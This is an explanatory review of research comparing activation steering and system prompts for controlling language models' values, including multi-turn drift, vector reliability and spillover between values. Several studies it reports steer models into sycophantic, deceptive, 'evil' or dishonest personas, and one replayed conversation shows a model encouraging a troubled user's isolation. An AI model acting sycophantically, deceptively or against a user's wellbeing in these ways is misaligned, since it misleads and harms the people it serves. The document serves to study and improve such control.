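According to a theoretical result in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), steering almost surely puts a model into an internal state that no prompt could produce. This is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than it may seem, because prompts consist of whole tokens while a vector can shift activations by any amount, so an exact match would be a coincidence. Some prompt might still come very close to the steered state, a possibility the paper leaves for future work. The result also means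 a model that behaves well under every prompt might still behave badly under steering.

### Steering as a prior, context as evidence

Bigelow and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how the two methods could work together. They treat a model's answer as a choice between two characters, such as its usual assistant character and a narcissist. In Bayesian statistics, the probability of each character depends on its prior (how likely it was to begin with) and on the evidence seen since. They propose that steering changes the prior, while the prompt's text adds evidence.

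Both contributions add up on the log-odds scale, where 0 means 50%:

log-odds = b + am + γNᵏ

Here b is the model's default leaning, m is the strength of the steering vector and a is how sensitive the model is to it. N is the number of examples in the prompt, γ sets how much they count, and k is below 1, so each new example counts for less than the one before.

Suppose a model's log-odds of answering in character start at −2, which is a 12% chance. Steering that adds 1.5 raises them to −0.5, or 38%, and so would examples that add 1.5. Using both raises them to +1, or 73%. So steering adds 26 percentage points by itself but 35 on top of the examples, even though it adds the same amount to the log-odds.

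The formula also predicts when a model will switch from mostly refusing the character to mostly adopting it. With γ = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the model in this example reaches 50% at 16 examples without steering, because 0.5 × √16 = 2. Steering adds 1.5, as much as nine examples would, so one example is then enough. A small change in either method can therefore have a large effect on a model that is already near the threshold.

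The researchers tested the account mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used five sets of 1,000 statements written for characters that an assistant normally rejects, such as a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning, and asked the model whether it would say each one. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions answered in character, and the researchers also steered the model with CAA vectors of varying strength. They fitted the formula to the results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behaviour at others.

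The formula's predictions correlated with the observed probabilities at 0.98. This is impressive for a formula with four adjustable numbers, though a high correlation is easier to get when the behaviour ranges from almost never to almost always. Predicting how many examples the model needs before it switches is a harder test, and there the correlation was 0.97. The formula also worked on a task that involved no character, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

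This is hard to apply to values mainly because the "context" was a long series of examples. A value prompt usually gives an instruction and a definition, and the formula can't be used to work out how many examples an instruction is equivalent to. Under the formula, supportive context also can't backfire, but the audit of moral choices described earlier found cues that often backfired in GPT-5.2.

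The account has limits even for prompts that use examples. It covers a choice between two options, whereas advice may involve several values at once. It fits a model's average behaviour but not its individual answers, and it stops holding when the steering is too strong. In one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The researchers speak of a model's "beliefs", but the data show only that the effects of prompting and steering add up in a regular way, which other mechanisms could also produce.

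### Steering that imitates a prompt

If a prompt is a kind of steering, a steering method might be able to copy it. Heyman and Vandeputte tried this in May 2026 with a method called Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR).

They first examined their finding that prompts affect some tokens much more than others. They took an answer that a model had written under a prompt, ran the same words through the model without the prompt, and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. In answers that a prompt had made sycophantic, the prompt's influence was strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could have turned towards flattery or away from it.

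PSR copies this pattern by letting the strength depend on the hidden state:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + c) · v

As before, v is the steering vector and α the overall strength. The new part, w · h + c, works like a linear probe that estimates how much steering a token needs. If it comes to 2 at the start of a sentence, the method adds 2αv there. If it comes to −1 in the middle of a name, the method adds nothing.

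The researchers trained v, w and c to make the steered hidden states match those of the prompted model. They used only prompted answers that were coherent and showed the trait. One version of PSR acts at a single layer, and another at all layers.

The researchers tested PSR on three of the traits from the persona vectors study: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. An LLM judge scored how strongly the answers showed each trait. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted each steering method until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table gives average scores out of 100.

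| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Fixed strength, trained to match the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed strength, trained to match the prompt, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

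Varying the strength from token to token helped every model when the method acted on a single layer. When it acted on all layers, a fixed strength did about as well as a varying one. The improvement over an ordinary vector therefore came mostly from imitating the prompt and acting on all layers, and less from adjusting the strength at each token.

The measurements of hidden states suggest why a fixed strength can work. Just after a constant push at one layer, the hidden states were further from the prompted states than they were without steering. In later layers they became more similar to the prompted states, as the model's processing spread the effect more selectively across the tokens. All-layer PSR matched the prompted states more closely still. On sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, from layer 10 onwards, the effect of all-layer PSR on the hidden states resembled the original prompt's effect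 more than the effect of a differently worded prompt for the same trait did.

The all-layer version of PSR also outscored prompts on AxBench, where prompts had beaten ordinary steering vectors by a wide margin. On the part of the benchmark that covers layer 20, it scored 0.87 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.73 for the prompt, and 1.12 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.08. It scored higher because it expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the user's request.

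Prompts still did better on some formatting instructions. On Gemma-2-9B, the prompt achieved 85.7% accuracy and the best version of PSR achieved 71.9%, although the two were close on three other models. Some of these instructions include a variable detail, such as the number of sections in an answer, and a single direction can't represent every number. A request to favour tradition has no such detail, but a conditional request might cause similar trouble.

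Heyman and Vandeputte did not test Schwartz values, and PSR depends on having a prompt that already works. PSR may also copy the prompt's side effects, because the filter on the training answers checks only for the target trait and coherence. In their ICML summary, they add that PSR handles single instructions and can't yet replace a full system prompt.

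## Whether control lasts through a conversation

Most of the results so far come from single answers, but people who ask for advice usually write back. The woman choosing between the festival and the course might object to the first answer, mention that her mother has been ill, then ask how to word an email to the school. If a developer wants the chatbot to give weight to tradition, it should still do so in its seventh answer. Supporters of activation steering have reason to expect it to do better here, because a vector acts on every token while a prompt stays at the start of an ever longer text.

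### Ten turns with a user who takes sides

In October 2026, Liscio and colleagues compared the two methods over whole conversations. They wrote ten scenarios, five of which set self-direction against security, as in deciding whether to leave a stable job for freer but less predictable work. The other five set universalism against power, as in deciding whether to share useful information with other teams or keep it as an advantage.

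The assistant was Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.1-70B. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, played the user for ten turns and pushed the assistant towards either the value the researchers were steering for or its opposite. The researchers wrote a fixed first user message for each scenario, so the pushing began only with the user's second message.

They tested a fixed system prompt, fixed CAA, and a version of each that adapts to the conversation. In adaptive prompting, a judge model rates every answer from −2 to 2 for the target value. A negative rating adds a reminder before the next answer, with firmer wording after a −2. Adaptive CAA changes the steering strength according to the hidden state:

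α′ = α · σ(−h · a)

Here a is the steering vector, h is the hidden state, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If h · a is 2, the state already points towards the target and the method uses 12% of the full strength. If h · a is −2, it uses 88%. The strength never reaches 100%, and both versions of CAA use the same α, so the adaptive version always steers more weakly. Some of its benefits may come from weaker steering rather than from adapting.

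### Average effect and net drift

After each answer, a linear probe scored the two competing values. The researchers put the scores on a common scale and subtracted one from the other to get A, the lean of the answer at that turn. A positive A means that the answer leans towards the value the model favours by default, which was self-direction in one trade-off and universalism in the other. Two numbers then summarise a conversation:

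average effect = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₁₀) / 10

net drift = A₁₀ − A₁

The average, which Liscio and colleagues call the "temporal effect", can hide an early drop. When they prompted Qwen3-14B towards self-direction and the user pulled towards security, A started at 2.10, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn, and stayed there. The net drift was −1.96, so the last answer scored about 0.14. If the nine later answers averaged 0.25, the average effect would be 0.44, and almost half of it would come from the first answer. A developer who saw only the average would think the prompt was still working well.

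The prompt's weakening effect explains only part of this drop. With the same user and no prompt, Qwen's lean still fell by 1.18, because its first answer, given before the user argues for security, strongly favours self-direction by default. The prompt's contribution therefore shrank by about 0.78. The weakening is clearer in Llama-3.1-70B, whose lean fell from 1.13 to 0.40 with the prompt and barely changed without it. Llama-3.1-8B's lean held steady between 0.55 and 0.83, so a prompt's effect does not always fade.

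### The pull of the default

In 48 cases (three models, two trade-offs, two directions and four methods), the steering promoted one value and the user pushed for the opposing one. In 39 of them, the average effect favored the model's default value, which was sometimes the one promoted by the steering and sometimes the user's. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the model's default than on whether the steering or the user promotes a value, or on the method used.

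This count may understate the effect of steering because it uses zero as the dividing line. Suppose a model's default lean is +0.5, steering moves it by −0.4, and the user moves it by +0.4. The result is +0.5, which counts as a win for the default even though steering had as much effect as the user. The 39 cases do show that steering rarely overturned a default while a user was defending it.

When the user already agreed with the values being steered toward, steering added little to the user's own influence on Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts did have some additional effect on Llama-3.1-70B.

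The table gives the net drift when the steering and the user both favoured the value the model does not favour by default. Positive numbers mean the answers drifted back towards the default. Numbers in brackets are coherence scores out of 100 from an LLM judge.

| Target | Model | Prompt | Adaptive prompt | CAA | Adaptive CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Qwen3-14B | −0.09 (78.5) | −0.39 (81.4) | −0.06 (25.0) | −0.86 (46.3) |
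| Security | Llama-3.1-8B | +1.25 (92.8) | +1.04 (93.1) | −0.48 (28.5) | −0.37 (74.1) |
| Security | Llama-3.1-70B | +0.89 (92.9) | +0.92 (92.8) | −0.14 (79.3) | −0.14 (84.2) |
| Power | Qwen3-14B | +0.41 (82.6) | +0.13 (78.4) | −0.98 (61.1) | −0.05 (78.7) |
| Power | Llama-3.1-8B | +1.15 (92.7) | +0.18 (92.9) | −0.13 (84.8) | −0.11 (93.0) |
| Power | Llama-3.1-70B | +0.94 (92.7) | +0.56 (92.9) | −0.44 (91.7) | −0.12 (92.6) |

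The prompted Llama models drifted a long way back. Llama-3.1-8B, prompted towards power, moved in that direction for three or four turns and then reversed. By the seventh turn its answers leaned towards universalism, although the prompt and the user both favoured power. Qwen's small drift on security is weaker evidence of lasting control than it seems, because its answers moved 1.18 towards security when the user pushed that way without a prompt.

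Reminders helped in some of these cases. With adaptive prompting, Llama-3.1-8B favoured power throughout. Liscio and colleagues write that adaptive prompting did no better than a fixed prompt for self-direction and security, which is roughly true in the table above. But when the user pulled towards the default, reminders reduced the drift of both Llama models in both trade-offs. For Llama-3.1-70B prompted towards security, drift fell from 1.35 to 0.30. These are averages over five scenarios that varied a lot, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

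### Silent drift and visible loops

CAA reverted less than prompts did, but it often ruined the text. Qwen's coherence score fell from 83.5 without steering to 25.0 when CAA pushed it towards security, and 74% of its sentences closely repeated something from an earlier turn, compared with 9% without steering. In one conversation about leaving a stable job, CAA pushed Llama-3.1-70B towards security while the user argued for independence. The model gave readable answers for four turns, but in the fifth it repeated the words "lack of" until it reached the length limit.

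A user would notice this at once, and a developer could catch it with a program that counts repeated phrases. It is much harder to notice when a prompt's effect fades. If a chatbot told to respect tradition gradually starts encouraging the woman to skip the festival, every answer will still read well, and she cannot know what the developer intended. The developer would have to score late answers for the target value to find the problem, and testing only opening answers would miss it.

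The breakdown depends heavily on which value the model is pushed towards. The Llama models kept their fluency when CAA pushed them towards self-direction, but the smaller model scored 24.5 for coherence when CAA pushed it towards universalism and the user agreed. That model favours universalism by default, so opposing a default can't be the only cause of the loss of coherence.

Coherence also depends on steering strength. When Llama-3.1-8B was steered towards security, its coherence fell from 90.3 at α = 3 to 28.5 at α = 4 and 11.6 at α = 5. The researchers chose 4 because weaker settings had little effect on the values. They used the same strength for both directions, and a developer could probably do better by tuning each separately. Still, the range of useful strengths seems narrow, and Qwen's text was already becoming incoherent at the lowest strength they tried.

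### How far to trust the scores

The probe is only moderately accurate, as described earlier. Random errors would partly cancel out over many conversations, so errors that favour one method are the bigger concern.

One such error could come from the training data, because Liscio and colleagues used the same texts to fit the probe and to build the steering vectors. If the examples of self-direction often mentioned travel, the vector would push the model to talk about travel, and the probe would register that as self-direction even though the researchers remove the vector before taking a reading. Prompts get no similar advantage, so the comparison may overstate how well CAA works relative to prompting.

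Scores for looping text are also hard to interpret. The answer that got stuck on "lack of" scored +0.87 towards self-direction, the same as the model's fluent first answer, although the vector was pushing towards security. Loops can also make a method look stable. Where CAA collapsed in Llama-3.1-8B, its scores changed by only 0.13 to 0.20 from one turn to the next, compared with 0.39 to 0.77 for the other methods. Liscio and colleagues attribute this to the repetition, since near-identical text gets near-identical scores. Low drift in the rows with poor coherence is therefore weak evidence that the value lasted.

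The best evidence that the vectors' effects last comes from the two Llama models steered towards power, where the text stayed mostly fluent and the answers did not revert. However, the probe measures power less accurately than the other three values. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.24 to 0.30 with the labels for power, compared with about 0.75 for security.

A change in score can also reflect a change of subject. In one conversation, a user worried about giving up a salary asked how large a safety net to have. The model suggested saving enough for six to twelve months, and the probe scored the answer −0.50, towards security. That answer is sensible whatever value the developer wants to favour. Some of the measured drift probably occurs because conversations move from whether to do something to how to do it safely.

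### Why prompts fade

The usual explanation is that a model pays less attention to its prompt as the conversation grows. For each token it processes, the model divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens so far. If it divided this equally, a 100-token prompt would get half of the attention after 100 further tokens and 5% after 1,900. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) proposed this explanation after tracking attention to the system prompt in a small Llama 2 model. The prompt's share dropped sharply between turns and stayed roughly level within them.

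Attention to a prompt is not the same as influence, however. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured influence more directly by giving a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written text. Any remaining difference in the hidden states had to come from the prompts. After t tokens, the difference was roughly proportional to

t^(−k), with k between about 0.55 and 0.7

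in trained models, beyond their first few layers. At that rate, text ten times as long leaves only 20% to 28% of the difference.

Xiang also increased models' attention to the instruction. They followed it better but also echoed it more, so a model prompted to value tradition might keep mentioning tradition. The experiments used small models, and the measurements of fading did not involve value instructions. They also left out the model's own earlier answers, which in a real conversation reflect the prompt and stay in the context, and so should help the prompt last.

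Dilution fits the steady decline in Llama-3.1-70B better than the sudden drop in Qwen, which came just as the user began to argue for security. Lu and colleagues found a similar role for the user's latest message when they studied how models drift from their usual assistant character. They ran conversations of up to 15 turns between models and simulated users, 100 for each of four kinds, and measured how assistant-like the models' hidden states were. Models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI.

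The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on this scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the answer had moved since the previous turn. So a model's position depended mainly on what the user had just written, although the earlier conversation had shaped that message.

This complicates the idea that models return to their defaults, because the models in this study had no system prompt and drifted away from their default character. A user's messages may pull a model towards its defaults or away from them, depending on the topic. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy may add to the effect, because training rewards models for giving socially desirable replies.

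Lu and colleagues also tried activation capping, described earlier, on whole conversations. When they replayed one in which Qwen had encouraged a troubled user's isolation, the capped model gently suggested contact with other people. But to make a model give unusually strong weight to tradition, a developer would have to set the minimum along a tradition vector instead of the assistant direction. Lu and colleagues leave profiles of values to future work.

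### Why steering errors build up

Activation steering has a different problem, which comes from caching. A model caches some of its intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it does not have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. If the developer added a steering vector at those earlier tokens, the cached results include its effect. Later tokens read from the cache, so they are affected by some of the earlier steering as well as by the vector the developer adds to them directly.

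In a toy version of this, each token gets a direct push of 1 plus half the average push on all earlier tokens. The first token gets 1, the second 1.5 and the third 1.625, and the total per token gradually approaches 2. A steering strength that works for one short answer could then be too strong for a long conversation. Repetition also reinforces itself, since a phrase that appears several times in a model's context becomes more likely to appear again in its output.

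*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) avoids the build-up by changing the cache once, after the model has read the prompt, and not steering later tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) tested steering for only a short stretch, sometimes a single token. Across four models and five tasks, this often preserved more of the model's general ability with similar control. However, both methods, like a prompt, act on only a small, fixed part of a growing text, so their effect may fade in the same way.

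Another option is to keep steering throughout but only where it is needed. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then used vectors for honesty and compassion to counteract them. A classifier set a boundary m between good and bad hidden states along the vector v. Their gentlest method acts only when a state's projection p is below that boundary:

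h′ = h + 2α(m − p)v

With α = 1, a state whose projection p is below m moves to its mirror image on the other side of m. If m = 1 and p = −0.5, the method adds 3v and the projection becomes 2.5. If p = 0.9, it adds only 0.2v, and if p = 1.4, it does nothing.

The honesty conversations lasted five turns and the compassion ones ten. Fixed steering and the selective methods all restored the desired trait for the whole conversation. Fixed steering caused the most repetition, and responses became less coherent over the ten turns about compassion. The mirror method caused the least repetition, and on honesty its responses were about as free of repetition as those of an unsteered model with an honest prompt.

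Adaptive CAA borrows from this approach but never switches off completely, so its failures in Liscio and colleagues' study do not rule out the mirror method for values. But Herbster and colleagues had an easier task, because developers already train models to be honest and compassionate, so the vectors were pushing the models back towards their defaults. Steering towards security or power usually pushes a model away from its defaults. The boundary may also be harder to set for values. On Llama, even neutral text often fell near or below the honesty boundary, and one of the selective methods damaged the model's general abilities as a result. Most ordinary sentences express no view of tradition, so a tradition vector with such a boundary might act almost all the time.

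A better vector may help more than a better rule for when to apply it. Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B on five topics, such as islands and medicines regulation, and counted the answers that were both fluent and on topic. With CAA, that share fell from 36% in the first three turns to 10% in the last three, mostly because the model got stuck in loops. It fell from 91% to 71% with a one-line system prompt and from 93% to 80% with their own filtered vector.

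The filtered vector kept nearly every answer on topic, but the share of fluent answers fell from 98% to 83%. Answers steered by the prompt all stayed fluent, though a growing share went off topic. Liscio and colleagues found the same trade-off in a much more severe form. This test was also less demanding, because talking about islands doesn't conflict with any of the model's default values and the simulated user never argued for anything else.

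## How reliable and precise value vectors are

A vector for tradition is useful only if it makes a model give more weight to tradition on most questions without changing much else. Steering studies usually report an average over many questions. That average can hide questions on which the vector had the opposite effect, as well as changes in values that nobody measured.

### Failures on single inputs

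Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked at how CAA changes the model's answer to each question separately. They steered Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality, its political and ethical attitudes, and potentially dangerous behaviour. For each set, they built a vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 other questions.

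Each question had one answer that matched the target behaviour and one that didn't. A model gives every possible answer a logit, a raw score that it then converts into a probability, and the researchers measured the gap

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

with and without steering. If m falls from 1.0 to 0.4, the matching answer drops from 73% to 60% when those are the only two options, so steering has backfired on that question.

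The average effect was positive, but m moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% between sets. Even in the six sets that responded best, m moved the wrong way on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions, according to Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Many of these movements may have been too small to change the model's answer, so users might notice failures less often than this. Blandfort and colleagues found that prompts can also backfire, but their audit counted only statistically significant effects, so its rate isn't comparable with Braun's.

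Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues built each vector in seven ways, varying whether the prompts included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. Depending on the version, the vectors steered the model the wrong way on 29% to 43% of questions, and no version was consistently best. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 (almost perpendicular), yet worked about equally well on average. They often succeeded on different questions, so a vector's name and average score are poor guides to its effect on a particular input.

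Two properties of the training data did predict steering success. The first is how closely the differences between paired examples align in direction. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. The differences (2, 5) and (2, −5) have the same average, but each has a similarity of only 0.37 with it. CAA would produce the same vector from both sets, although it describes the second set badly. Sets with more closely aligned differences had larger steering effects and fewer failures.

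The other property is how far apart the two groups of examples lie along the vector, relative to their spread:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the examples with and without the behaviour, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and, assuming bell-shaped distributions, a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random one without it only about 76% of the time.

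A developer can calculate both numbers before steering anything. More data helps up to a point, and about 150 examples gave a stable vector for most behaviours. Braun's explanation for the remaining unreliability is that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model. This is plausible but hard to establish. In the thesis, another kind of classifier could separate the examples even for behaviours that steered poorly, but with 1,000 examples and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a classifier can separate almost any two groups.

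These results all come from one model released in 2023, at one layer and mostly at one steering strength. Nobody has run the same analysis on free-form advice about Schwartz values, where a failure might be an answer that praises tradition and then recommends the course.

### How much strength a vector can bear

If a vector has too little effect, the obvious response is to increase its strength. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested how far this works for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from 200 examples, tried strength coefficients from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

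As steering strength increased, models usually expressed the behaviour more, up to a peak, and then less. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, so answers were getting worse while the behaviour was still getting stronger. A few behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

The results also varied by type of behaviour. These are average scores out of 100 for how strongly the answers showed it:

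| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can strengthen a general disposition but can't supply the facts needed to speak as a particular person. This is encouraging for value steering, because a Schwartz value is closer to a personality trait than to an impression of Marie Curie. But in the tests of different strengths, personality traits peaked lower than character types and declined sooner, and Bas and Novak don't reconcile that with the table. Across the whole study, steered responses were also much less coherent and relevant than prompted ones. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompts, while relevance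 averaged 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompts.

They also found that the distance between the two groups of training examples did not predict success (the correlation was −0.05). This does not necessarily contradict Braun and colleagues, who used d′, which divides the distance by the spread of the examples. The studies also measured success differently, one by changes in answer probabilities and the other by a judge's scores.

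Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain mathematically why more strength eventually stops helping. In their simplified model, steering at strength α changes the probability of a next word z from p(z) to something proportional to

p(z) · exp(α · M(z))

where M(z) measures how much likelier the word is after texts that express the concept than after texts that don't. Suppose a model is choosing between three words while a developer steers it towards tradition:

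| α | "course" (M = 0) | "family" (M = 1) | "traditions" (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 97.8% |

At first the push makes both related words more likely. Then "traditions" keeps gaining while "family" becomes less likely, and by α = 6 the model would write "traditions" almost every time. Useful advice about the festival needs all three words, so an intermediate α works best. In tests on eleven language models, the probability of most words related to a concept rose and then fell as the push grew stronger, while the probability of a few kept rising.

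The same analysis shows that a small push of strength α raises the model's overall prediction error roughly in proportion to α², so doubling a weak push roughly quadruples the added error. At extreme strengths, the vector dominates the hidden state, and the model's next word no longer depends on what the user asked. The peak also shifts from one input to another, so no single coefficient is best for every question. This favors methods such as ConVA, which set the strength separately for each hidden state.

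Because layers differ so much in scale, developers shouldn't copy a coefficient from someone else's paper. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used one set of coefficients at two layers of a model with 2 billion weights. The hidden states at the later layer were about 2.5 times as large, so the same coefficients steered the model more strongly there, and coherence collapsed. Xenos and colleagues avoid this by setting the strength as a fraction of each hidden state's length, much as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did.

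Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the strength in two steps. The developer first finds the strength at which the text breaks down or stops responding to the question, and rules out anything stronger. Within the remaining range, the developer picks the strength that expresses the value most while keeping the loss of quality below a set limit. Because vectors differ so much, the developer has to repeat this search for each value, direction and model, on questions like those users will ask. More training examples may widen the usable range. For a vegan character, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples could be used with larger coefficients before quality collapsed.

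A check that takes less compute can narrow the search. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) looks at which words the model's output layer associates with a direction. This predicted which concepts could be steered, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models, and which layer to use. However, the method relies on a concept having recognisable target words, and a model can give weight to tradition without using the word "tradition".

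### When one value moves another

Even at a well-chosen strength, a vector may change values that the developer wanted to leave alone. Suppose the unit vectors for tradition and conformity are t = (1, 0) and c = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. A hidden state of (0.5, 0.5) has a projection of 0.5 on tradition and 0.7 on conformity.

Adding 2t gives (2.5, 0.5). This raises the projection on tradition by 2, to 2.5, but it also raises the projection on conformity by 1.2, to 1.9. In general, pushing by α along one vector changes the projection on another by α times their cosine similarity. If a vector for self-direction had a similarity of −0.8 with tradition, the same push would lower the projection on self-direction by 1.6.

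The developer could remove the overlap by steering with t − 0.6c = (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to c. Adding twice this vector leaves conformity at 0.7 but raises tradition by only 1.28. If deference to elders is part of what makes a text traditional, the subtraction removes some of that too. Projections may not match the model's answers, so researchers also have to measure spillover in behaviour.

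*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) did both. They collected 26,428 questions, each with one answer that fits a value and one that is neutral about it. The 20 values are the 19 in Schwartz's refined theory plus objectivity. Most of the value-aligned answers came from human-written arguments, and a language model wrote most of the neutral ones. In an audit of 100 generated answers, 89 were valid.

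With 20 values on the circle, each step is 18 degrees, so the theory predicts that two values k steps apart should have a similarity of

cos(18° × k)

The predicted similarity is 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. The researchers compared these predictions with the actual similarities between vectors for all 190 pairs of values, using seven steering methods.

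Four of the methods, including CAA, derive the vector from how the model represents the two sets of answers. On Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the similarities between their vectors correlated with the theory's predictions at 0.27 to 0.51, with CAA at 0.46. The other three methods search for a vector that makes the model choose the target answer, and their correlations were close to zero (0.03 to 0.12). Two of these three still raised accuracy on the target value about as much as most of the first four did, so a developer who tested only the target value would have missed the difference.

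A correlation of 0.51 is clear evidence of some circular structure, but it leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the ranking of pairs unexplained. The fit improved with model size. For CAA, the correlation was 0.25 in the Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights and 0.46 in the one with 9 billion. It was only 0.24 in the version of the 9-billion model trained to follow instructions. Most chatbots have had such training, so the weaker result is probably the more relevant one. It is also consistent with the results of Han and colleagues, who found only weak evidence for the detailed circle in instruction-tuned models.

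To measure spillover in behaviour, the researchers steered towards each value in turn and recorded how often the model chose the answer aligned with each of the other 19. With CAA and similar methods, the gains were largest for neighbouring values and shrank with distance around the circle. With the other three methods, this pattern was weak on Qwen and reversed on Llama 3.1 8B, where opposing values gained more than neighbouring ones.

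Abootorabi and colleagues write that steering with the better methods suppresses opposing values, but their measure doesn't establish this, because they subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average gain of each target before comparing values. If the tradition vector raises conformity by 8 points and stimulation by 2, and its average effect is 5, the first adjustment alone gives conformity a score of +3 and stimulation −3, even though stimulation rose. They also subtracted the average of all 20 vectors before comparing directions, so the measured fit to the circle excludes anything the vectors share, which steering with CAA still adds.

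The behavioural results are noisy too. The researchers used 200 examples per value and kept a tenth for testing. With only about 20 test questions, one changed answer moves a value's accuracy by five points. The average pattern over all 380 ordered pairs of values is therefore more reliable than the result for any single pair.

### How VIAS tries to isolate a value

The part that value vectors share can be very large. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied 21 values that an employer might want a workplace assistant to follow, such as confidentiality and innovation. They first built vectors by contrasting answers that followed all the values relevant to a situation with answers that violated them all. The 21 vectors were almost identical, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94 in three models. Each mostly captured the difference between complying and misbehaving,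 much like the compliance component that Han and colleagues found in prompted vectors.

VIAS, short for value-isolating activation steering, changes how the examples are made:

1. Take a workplace situation that involves at least two of the values, and choose one as the target.
2. Have the model answer under a prompt that lists all the relevant values.
3. Have it answer again under the same prompt with only the target value left out.
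4. Keep the pair only if an LLM judge finds that the first answer complies with the target value, the second does not, and both comply with at least half of the other values.
5. Build the value's vector from the remaining pairs by a difference in means, as in CAA.

When confidentiality conflicts with innovation, both prompts might ask for innovation, but only one would mention confidentiality. If the second answer shares a client's data and the first does not, the two should differ mostly in how they treat confidentiality.

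The overlap fell sharply in two of the three models. The average absolute cosine similarity dropped from 0.94 to 0.09 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.91 to 0.10 in Mistral-7B, but only from 0.94 to 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini. Some of the drop could be noise, because vectors built from few examples contain more random error, which by itself lowers their overlap. For Qwen, only 384 of roughly 2,965 candidate pairs passed the checks, or about 18 per value.

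Less overlap did not make it possible to control each value independently. Mittal and colleagues divided the average change in compliance with the target value by the average size of the changes in the other values. For example, if the target rises by 2 points and the others move by an average of 4 points in either direction, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio was −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi. On average, steering towards a value slightly reduced compliance with it in Qwen and Mistral, and the target value changed less than the others in all three models.

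This test is harsh on the vectors. It used only 16 situations per value, and random fluctuations inflate the ratio's denominator, which ignores their sign, but tend to cancel out in the numerator. Still, noise alone doesn't explain why the target didn't rise in two of the models.

VIAS did slightly better at its practical goal of getting models to comply with every relevant value at once. It combined the differences for all the values into one vector. Without a prompt listing the values, the share of situations with full compliance rose from 60.8% to 62.4% in Qwen, from 63.9% to 66.1% in Mistral and from 61.6% to 66.2% in Phi. The usable range of steering strengths was narrow. Mistral did best at coefficients of 6 to 8, but compliance fell to 36.4% at 12.

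### Telling expected spillover from a defect

Defenders of value vectors can reply that people's values are correlated too. Someone who cares a lot about tradition usually cares about conformity as well, so a tradition vector that didn't affect conformity would be incomplete. Abootorabi and colleagues add that the circle is an idealised model that even human questionnaire data fit only approximately, so a language model shouldn't be expected to fit it perfectly.

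This is a good defence of some spillover, but the circle describes how values vary between people and doesn't establish what happens to a person's other values when one changes. Schwartz's theory also gives no reason for a tradition vector to lower factual accuracy or to raise all the values together.

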